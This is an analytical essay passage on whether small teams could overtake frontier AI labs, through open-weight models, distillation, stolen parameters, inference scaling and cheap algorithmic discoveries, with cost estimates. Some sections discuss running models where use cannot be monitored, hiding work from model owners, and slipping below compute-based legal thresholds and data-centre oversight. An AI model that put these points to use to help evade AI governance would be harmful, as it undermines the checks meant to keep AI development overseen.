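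*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same pattern. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026.

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
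| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science questions but does much worse on the private test. CAISI judges GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the open-weight model GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities, and it doesn't know whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

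Since then the lag doesn't seem to have shrunk much. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and beat the newest American models in a test of website programming. Axios responded with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual test in September and six to seven months on cyberattacks in October.

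These measurements only cover models that the closed companies let others test. The lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A company can keep its parameters secret, but it has to show customers the model's answers, and a rival can learn from those. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and records what it writes. The developer usually discards the answers that turn out to be wrong. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. For a question *x* and an answer with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, training reduces

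$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *T* is the length of the answer. This is the loss from pretraining, with the teacher's text in place of text from the web. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student can learn from thousands of tokens of working. Otherwise it may get little more than the result, and for this reason the closed companies try to hide their models' reasoning. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an association of large AI companies, the student's ability depends partly on how many answers its developer can get and how much compute it has for training.

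Distillation can be extremely cheap. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made s1 from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B. They had a Google model write out solutions to 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and picked 1,000 of them for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on those took 26 minutes with 16 H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used, rose from 8 to 15 correct answers out of 30.

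The model can't have learned much mathematics from the 1,000 solutions, because training on all 59,000 took more than 50 times as much computing and added only one more correct answer. Most of its ability must have come from pretraining, which would cost about $5 million by the usual calculation, and the solutions got the model to use that ability.

DeepSeek found that a mid-sized model gains more from training on a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B solved 47 per cent of the AIME problems after DeepSeek gave it the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero. It solved 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's solutions.

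### Cheap reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. TinyZero, a project at Berkeley from January 2025, used it to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model the game Countdown, in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic on a few numbers. The model learned to try combinations, check the results and start again when they were wrong. The training cost less than $30. A version with half a billion parameters only guessed, even after training.

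A later experiment suggests that TinyZero mostly strengthened habits the model already had. With the same training, a Qwen model reached about 60 per cent on Countdown, while a Llama model of the same size reached about 30 per cent. Before this training, Qwen sometimes checked its work and backtracked, but Llama rarely did. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of these habits, it learned as well as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

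A group at Tsinghua University tested the same idea on several models by allowing many attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the models did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. In those experiments, the training made good answers more common without making new ones possible.

Nvidia researchers came to a different conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. The training took about 16,000 H100-hours, which costs about $32,000 at $2 an hour. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed however often it tried. A small team can therefore probably give a downloaded model new abilities, at least narrow ones.

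Large models also benefit from more post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. By October, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in Epoch AI's measure of cyberattack ability. But Z.ai was worth about $65 billion, so a small team might not be able to afford as much post-training.

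### The dispute over copying

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from those models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* made more detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. It identified Moonshot by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Fortune (2026) questioned where such copying ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself accepts that distillation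 is generally legitimate.

Collecting that much text would cost $800,000 if each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million. A small project could pay that, though it would be breaking Anthropic's terms.

American officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from American models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that AI researchers saw no evidence for this and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Then, on 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

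Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that, according to OpenAI, the campaign to draw out its models' hidden reasoning began on 1 July and involved more than 15,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot. It counted up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, which was too late to contribute to Kimi K3, released by Moonshot on 16 July, but those requests could have helped with a later version. OpenAI also said that Moonshot hadn't hacked its systems.

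An October report based on anonymous sources alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published technical evidence for this and that Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes some evidence from outside the companies, in a paper suggesting that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models.

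If the accusations are true, open models stay close to the frontier partly because closed companies have failed to prevent copying, and the lag could grow if those companies start preventing it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A student model may also fail to learn whatever its teacher's answers didn't cover. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved in 20 of the tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

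### Stolen models

Theft could remove the lag, and might give the thief a model that its developer hasn't released. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for model parameters. The highest would withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND judged that companies couldn't yet achieve it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not states or sophisticated insiders.

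This suggests that a state is the most likely thief, and a state that wanted to build superintelligence would probably run a large project. A small team might still benefit from a model that someone else stole or leaked. In 2023 Meta gave the parameters of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating freely on the internet within about two weeks.

Someone who steals a model gets it as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer still has its staff, its chips and its plans for the next model.

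### What it would take to overtake

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the hobbyist's server can hold. Five such servers could hold it and would cost about $700,000 a year to rent. Training all the parameters further takes more memory, perhaps 16 bytes per parameter, which would require about 560 H100s. The $10 million project could rent those for 100 days for $2.7 million.

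A small project could also start from an open-weight model without anyone noticing. AISI points out that people can run these models on private systems, where their use can't be monitored. Distillation from a closed model is harder to hide, since the model's owner receives every question.

To overtake the frontier, the project has to add an improvement worth more than its lag. By the earlier estimates, the frontier's training compute grows 5-fold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability 6-fold. Together these have the same effect as a 30-fold yearly increase in compute. A project that starts *m* months behind therefore needs a compute-equivalent gain of

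$$g > 30^{\,m/12}$$

| Lag at the start | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 |
| 6 months | 5.5 |
| 10 months | 17 |

A project that starts from nothing needs a gain of more than 70 just to pass Grok 4. The growth rates are rough and may have changed since 2025, but a good downloaded model clearly makes the task much easier. The time the project spends working adds to the lag, unless the project can transfer its improvement to newer open models as they come out.

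The improvement also has to work on a finished model. A new network design like the transformer wouldn't qualify, because the project would have to pretrain a new model and could use the downloaded one only as a teacher or an assistant. Training a model to reason at length does work on a finished model. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, anyone could already download Llama 3.1, and the reasoning training for R1 later cost $294,000. A small team that had discovered the method first could probably have afforded to use it, and its model might have been the best in the world at mathematics for a few months. After that, the large companies would have applied the same method to better models.

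A released model that could do AI research by itself would also let a team of ten run hundreds of copies of it as researchers, day and night, limited mainly by the chips the team could rent. If the model could improve itself on those chips, the team would have what Yudkowsky calls a seed AI without having had to invent one.

But the leader would have had better AI researchers for months by then, and far more chips to run them on. A six-month lag is also a bigger disadvantage when the frontier moves faster, and thezvi says that each month already contains more progress than before. If automated research tripled the pace, the 30-fold yearly gain would become 27,000-fold, and a project six months behind would need a gain of about 160-fold instead of 5.5-fold. The small team would also depend on someone releasing such a model, and a company that had one might prefer to keep it.

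## Inference-time computing and who gains from it

A team that rents or downloads a good model can get better results from it without further training. The team can let the model reason for longer, have it attempt the same problem many times, or set several copies to work together. People call these methods inference scaling because they use more computing to run the model. A small project can't afford a training run like Grok 4's, but it can rent a model that cost as much to train and spend a thousand times the usual amount on a single question.

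### How extra computing improves an answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so a question gets far more computing if the model writes 10,000 tokens of working before answering than if it answers immediately. The extra tokens also let it check its work, as R1-Zero learned to do. In September 2024, OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME problems. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the chart shows accuracy rising from about 20 to about 80 per cent with 100 times as much reasoning. Increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

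Longer reasoning can partly make up for less training. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that 10 times as much inference computing improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. The $10 million project could train a model of its own with about a seventieth of Grok 4's compute. On that estimate, it would make up the difference by spending between

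$$10^{\ln 70/\ln 10} = 70 \quad \text{and} \quad 10^{\ln 70/\ln 3} \approx 7{,}400$$

times as much computing on each question. That might be affordable for a few important questions, though not for a service with millions of users. But Ord also notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, so the higher figure may not be achievable at any price.

The benefit of making many attempts is easier to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

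$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Someone or something then has to pick out the right answer. A program can do this for a mathematical proof in a suitable format, or for software with good tests, but not for a business plan. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes.

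Copies of a model can also divide up a job or check one another's work, and different models can work together in the same way. Scientific American describes a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which a ChatGPT model that gets stuck can consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini. It solved six or seven of ten research-level maths problems, the best result in the comparison, but at significant cost.

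Changing how a model is run can sometimes improve its results without more spending. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes tests on the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high, with a sixth of the output tokens, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it worked. A small team that knows how to run a model well may therefore do better than a richer team that doesn't.

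### One researcher at the top of a leaderboard

In February 2026, Johan Land, working alone, held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) explains how he did it with rented models. His program sends each puzzle to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, up to 29 times in all. Some attempts use the grids as text, others use a picture of them, and the rest have a model write code that turns one grid into the other. If the early attempts agree, the program stops to save money.

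Otherwise, three more copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including the reasoning, and picks two answers. Land had found that a majority vote often failed on the hardest puzzles because most of the attempts were based on the same wrong idea. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more grids right than a majority vote would have, and judging accounted for 13 per cent of the total cost.

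| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Going from GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort to GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much and added 1.3 points. Land's system cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro and added 18.7. At his cost per puzzle, the whole official test of 120 puzzles came to about $4,700, which a hobbyist could pay. (That leaves out several months of his own work and whatever he spent on experiments.)

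This is good evidence that a small actor can get more out of a frontier model than its developer's own product does. But the advantage was temporary. Land submitted the system in December 2025 and writes that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. By July 2026 a single model had passed his system. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3 per cent at high effort and 90.4 per cent at maximum effort. The small difference is typical, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the benefit of longer reasoning usually levels off.

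Land also depended on his suppliers. During his own run on the public puzzles, 84 per cent of his 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. More attempts didn't help with every puzzle either. All 29 attempts failed on one where a person might see spaceships with particles at the exhaust end that have to move to the nose.

### Unsolved problems at $300 each

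The puzzles have known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a better test of whether money can buy something new, using open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 that he considered especially important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so a program can check the result and nobody has to choose between plausible answers. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

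Of the five models Epoch AI tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, including failed attempts. A small project could easily afford that, and Adamczewski and Bloom think a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

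Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost less than $5,000 in total, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI spent about 11 times as much as on the original test and found two and a half times as many solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", and would like the effect measured systematically. The results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the problem. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. To solve most of those 56, a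 small team with this model would probably have needed a better model more than a bigger budget.

Requiring a formal proof makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A team that could check ordinary proofs by hand might therefore solve more for the same money. On the other hand, Epoch AI's agent could already delegate work to other agents, and Adamczewski and Bloom report that this kind of agent was no more accurate than a basic one in an earlier test on other open conjectures.

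Individuals have had some success with research problems too. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with the first AI solution to a problem in another of Epoch's collections. The mathematicians who posed the problem in 2019 had tried several times to solve it.

### Models that nobody else can rent

On 1 August 2026, a month before Astra's release, OpenAI published ten results that an internal version of Astra had produced on long-standing problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Thousands of small teams could have paid that, but they could not rent the model.

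The $2,000 figure may understate what the results cost. Willison (2026) took it as the price of each solution, but points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. In the Erdős test, failures accounted for nearly all the spending. OpenAI's staff also chose the problems and helped prepare the manuscripts.

The internal model may not have been essential. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge that Claude Fable, which was already publicly available, reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours with a generic prompt and no internet access. If a fair comparison confirms this, a small team could have found some of the results first, but it would still have needed to pick the right problems without knowing that a solution was within reach.

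Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the test's 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### What a thousand agents cost

A large company can also run many more copies of a model. Suppose that an agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break. That speed is an assumption, and real agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to run. At $20 per million output tokens, AnotherWrapper (2026)'s listed price for Claude Opus 5.5, a year of its work costs

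$$50 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$32{,}000$$

This leaves out the charge for text the agent reads, which can be large in long jobs. The company that owns the model doesn't pay the list price. Its cost isn't public, so the last column uses an assumed cost of a quarter of the list price.

| Agents working for a year | At list price | Owner's cost, if a quarter of list price |
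|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| 317 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 1,000 | $32 million | $8 million |
| 30,000 | $950 million | $240 million |

Anthropic reportedly runs about 30,000 agents on one internal platform. Even at list price, a year of their work would cost only about a tenth of what the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026. The $10 million project could rent 317 such agents for a year, or about 127 GPT-6 Astra agents at the listed price of $50 per million tokens. It could rent more than 5,000 agents running DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at $1.19 per million, but they would be less capable.

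The benefit of running more agents depends on how often an attempt at the problem succeeds. If each agent makes one independent attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, 317 agents have a 96 per cent chance of solving the problem, so the other 29,683 add little. If the chance is one in 10,000, 317 agents have a 3 per cent chance and 30,000 have a 95 per cent chance. A small team can therefore compete on problems that the model solves fairly often, while the company has a large advantage on those it solves very rarely. The Erdős results suggest that the real advantage is smaller, because attempts at the same problem tended to succeed or fail together. But the company could also give its agents thousands of different problems.

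The number of agents the world's hardware can run is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that, on current trends, demand for long agent tasks will probably soon outgrow supply and drive up the price of the best models for people who rent access. Companies with their own chips could keep using them for research, although they would give up more revenue by doing so.

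### Turning inference into training

Inference can also produce training data, so the computing used to answer one question can improve the model's later answers. Ord describes how this worked in the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The network first suggested moves without search. A search program then called the network thousands of times to look further ahead, which produced better moves but took much more computing. Training then taught the network to suggest those better moves directly, and the cycle began again with a stronger network.

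On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the finished network scored 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network had therefore learned much of what search found, but by no means all of it.

If the same cycle worked for language models, a developer could use a lot of computing on hard problems, keep the answers that passed a check, and train the next model to find such answers quickly. Ord thinks this could speed up progress considerably, but is unsure whether it would work outside areas such as mathematics and programming, or whether the gains would soon level off. When he wrote in October 2025, no company had shown the cycle working for language models.

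A small team could try training an open-weight model on its own answers, although the team would have to pay for both the inference and the training. Someone who only rents a closed model gets its answers but not the parameters needed to improve it. The model's owner can use spare chips for both stages, and each round starts from a better model than the last.

### Whether the costs last

Heavy use of inference might also slow down whoever gets to human-level AI first. If a model needs 100 times as much computing to do a job, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. This counts against the basement scenario in particular, because a small team whose AI needed a lot of computing to perform well couldn't quickly turn it into a workforce of thousands unless it could rent or steal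 many more chips.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for signs of this in data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of running the agent by that length to get an hourly wage to compare with the $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

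At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (for Grok 4 and one of Anthropic's models) and $40 an hour (for OpenAI's o3). Near the limit of their ability, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour ones, half of which it still failed. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as agents become more capable, which would make the most impressive results impractical at first. The evidence covers only a few models, and METR's costs for the OpenAI ones were estimates that may have been several times too high.

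Epoch AI replied in February 2026, accepting that such costs can be high at first but doubting that they last. Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best when it came out, so the analysis couldn't show how much cheaper the same ability became later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Overall, Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

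Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how far reinforcement learning can replace inference. From OpenAI's o1 chart, Ord calculated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI objects that the company had removed the numbers from the chart's axis, and that training methods have probably improved a lot since then. If Epoch AI is right, developers can build more of the ability into the model through training, so using it costs less.

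Epoch AI seems to be right that costs are falling, which is consistent with the general fall in the price of a given ability. It acknowledges that the decline may slow, because very small models may never become good agents and cheap models may look better on benchmarks than they are. But a small team that wants to be first has to pay the initial price, and judging by Ord's figures, that is when costs are highest.

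### Renting in secret

As with distillation, the company that runs a closed model receives every request a project sends, and it also bills an account for them. OpenAI offers a mode in which it doesn't keep the data, and ARC Prize used this mode for the official test of Land's system. But OpenAI still processes the requests, and the mode also switched off the tools that let the model run and correct its own programs. If a team asked a rented model to help develop a much better way to train AI, it would be sending its idea to one of the few companies that could immediately use it on a large scale.

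Running an open-weight model on private hardware avoids this, but the team would start several months behind. If the team rented chips, their owner would see how much computing it used but not necessarily what for. Ord points out that inference doesn't need one huge data centre, because the copies can be split between separate sites. This would make export controls, checks on cloud customers and the monitoring of large data centres less effective.

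Laws based only on training compute would also miss some systems. The $10 million project's largest training run would fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. He still thinks the most capable systems will probably be those with large training runs, because they can use more inference too.

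Extra inference also makes stolen or downloaded parameters less valuable to anyone who wants to run a model at scale, since they still have to pay for the chips. Ord now thinks this reduces the parameters' importance only "somewhat", a qualification missing from the summary of his earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). But someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about making a weapon, could gain from inference scaling, because more models would be good enough when run with a large budget.

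A large company's progress may be the easiest thing to hide. If a developer uses inference to train a better model and keeps that model for its own staff, outsiders have no product to test. Ord notes that the AI Act requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market.

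## How much computing power it takes to discover a better algorithm

A small team that can't afford a frontier training run might still find an idea that makes such runs unnecessary. Two of the most important ideas in modern AI took little computing power to find. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that persuaded most of the field to use neural networks, on two gaming cards in five to six days. At peak speed, the cards could have done at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, which one H100 could do in roughly an hour. In 2017, the transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

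### Thirty-six discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether such cases are typical. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models these were based on. Where he could, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. The costs below assume, as before, H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour.

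| Innovation | Year | Published experiments (FLOP) | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $56 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to do part of a transformer's arithmetic) | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | $860 |
| Balancing model size and data (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $146,000 |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $217,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $535,000 |

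Multi-token prediction took the most computing power of the 36. All 36 together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $2 million, a fifth of the $10 million project's budget.

Some ideas need many chips but very little computation. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were new ways to do the same calculation, such as spreading a model across more machines. A short test can show that these work, but it requires a large cluster. Researchers tested one of them in 2021 on hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Renting that many for a day would cost the $10 million project $23,000.

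Barnett also calculated that a legal limit set at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an eight-chip limit, and the amount of research it would still have allowed helps to explain why they also want to ban publishing work on efficiency. Researchers under a limit could also have adapted by running their chips for longer or stopping weak experiments earlier.

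The compute needed for a discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine discoveries that used almost none. If that continues, the typical discovery in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $1.4 million. The $10 million project could afford seven of those if every attempt succeeded and it spent money on nothing else.

The main weakness of the figures is that they cover only published successes. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and most later tests on bigger models. They also leave out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. Although the discoveries took little computing power, outsiders didn't make most of them. By Barnett's classification, only 7 of the 36 came from universities.

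### What the companies spend on research

Research looks much more expensive in the budgets of large companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released or announced. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that never came out. These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the end of the year.

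Denain and Wu found a similar split at two much smaller companies. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu had expected followers to use a larger share of their computing for final runs, since a follower can see what worked for the leader and skip many experiments. Only MiniMax fits that expectation, and most of its difference from OpenAI disappears when its video models are excluded.

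The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on other research computing in 2024 would have paid for the published experiments behind all 36 innovations about 2,000 times over. Some of that money presumably went to failed ideas, and some to checking that good ones still worked in larger models. But much of it wasn't spent looking for better algorithms, and a company with plenty of chips will use them even when it learns little from each extra experiment. The spending therefore doesn't show that a decisive idea would cost billions to find, though it does show that the companies best placed to judge don't expect to make progress with a few cheap experiments.

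If the $10 million project divided its money as OpenAI did, it would have $9 million for research and $1 million for its final run. That run would use about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/700 of Grok 4's training compute.

### Ideas that fail in small tests

A small experiment may also be misleading. A new method could match the old one in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but its compute-equivalent gain could then grow about 2.1-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did.

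| Size of the test (FLOP) | Cost | Compute-equivalent gain of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | $1.40 | 0.2 |
| 10²⁰ | $140 | 1 |
| 10²² | $14,000 | 4.6 |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 21 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | $0.7 billion | 160 |

A student who tests the method at 10¹⁸ FLOP will find that it needs nearly five times as much compute as the old one, and will probably give up on it. The hobbyist with eight H100s could discover that the method is better at larger scale by doing a run of 10²² FLOP, which would take about five weeks, but would need a reason to try this despite the poor result at small scale.

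The mistaken 2020 advice about model size was a real example of this. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 2,600 times as much compute to correct it as Google had used to introduce the transformer. The transformer was much easier to recognise as an improvement, because it already far outperformed older networks at the sizes people could train in 2017.

Josephson thinks the need for large tests gives rich laboratories a lasting advantage. His team gained about 3.5-fold on its small model by combining three improvements that work at any size. By contrast, he estimates the gains from the most important scale-dependent improvements at 10-fold to 50-fold or more. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are now close in size to the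 largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal a promising idea without a frontier run.

If Josephson is right about that, a student or a hobbyist couldn't afford the testing, but the $10 million project could, because it can rent 2,000 H100s for 100 days. It would still be limited in how many ideas it could test, to about 700 at $14,000 each or only seven at $1.4 million each.

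Forethought adds that scale-dependent ideas get easier to find as computing power grows. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly written version tried today would be an enormous and obvious improvement over the older networks. A small team can therefore find such an idea early only if it recognises it from a much smaller improvement. If the team waits for clear evidence, a company with larger training runs will probably have found the idea already.

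### Could AI researchers make up for a lack of chips?

A team with few chips could try to use them better, by thinking harder about which experiments to run. AI might soon provide a great deal of that thinking. How much it would help depends on how far thought can replace experiments, which economists describe with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

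$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*F* is the effective amount of research, *K* the computing available for experiments and *L* the labour of people and AIs. The weight *γ* sets the relative importance of computing. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace computing. (When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ *L*^(1−γ).)

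Give computing and labour equal weight, start with one unit of each, and then add labour without adding any chips for experiments:

| Labour | Research if *σ* = 0.5 | Research if *σ* = 1 | Research if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If *σ* is 0.5, adding brilliant AIs to the team can never quite double the pace of research, however many join, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. But enough of them could make up for almost any shortage of chips if *σ* is 2.

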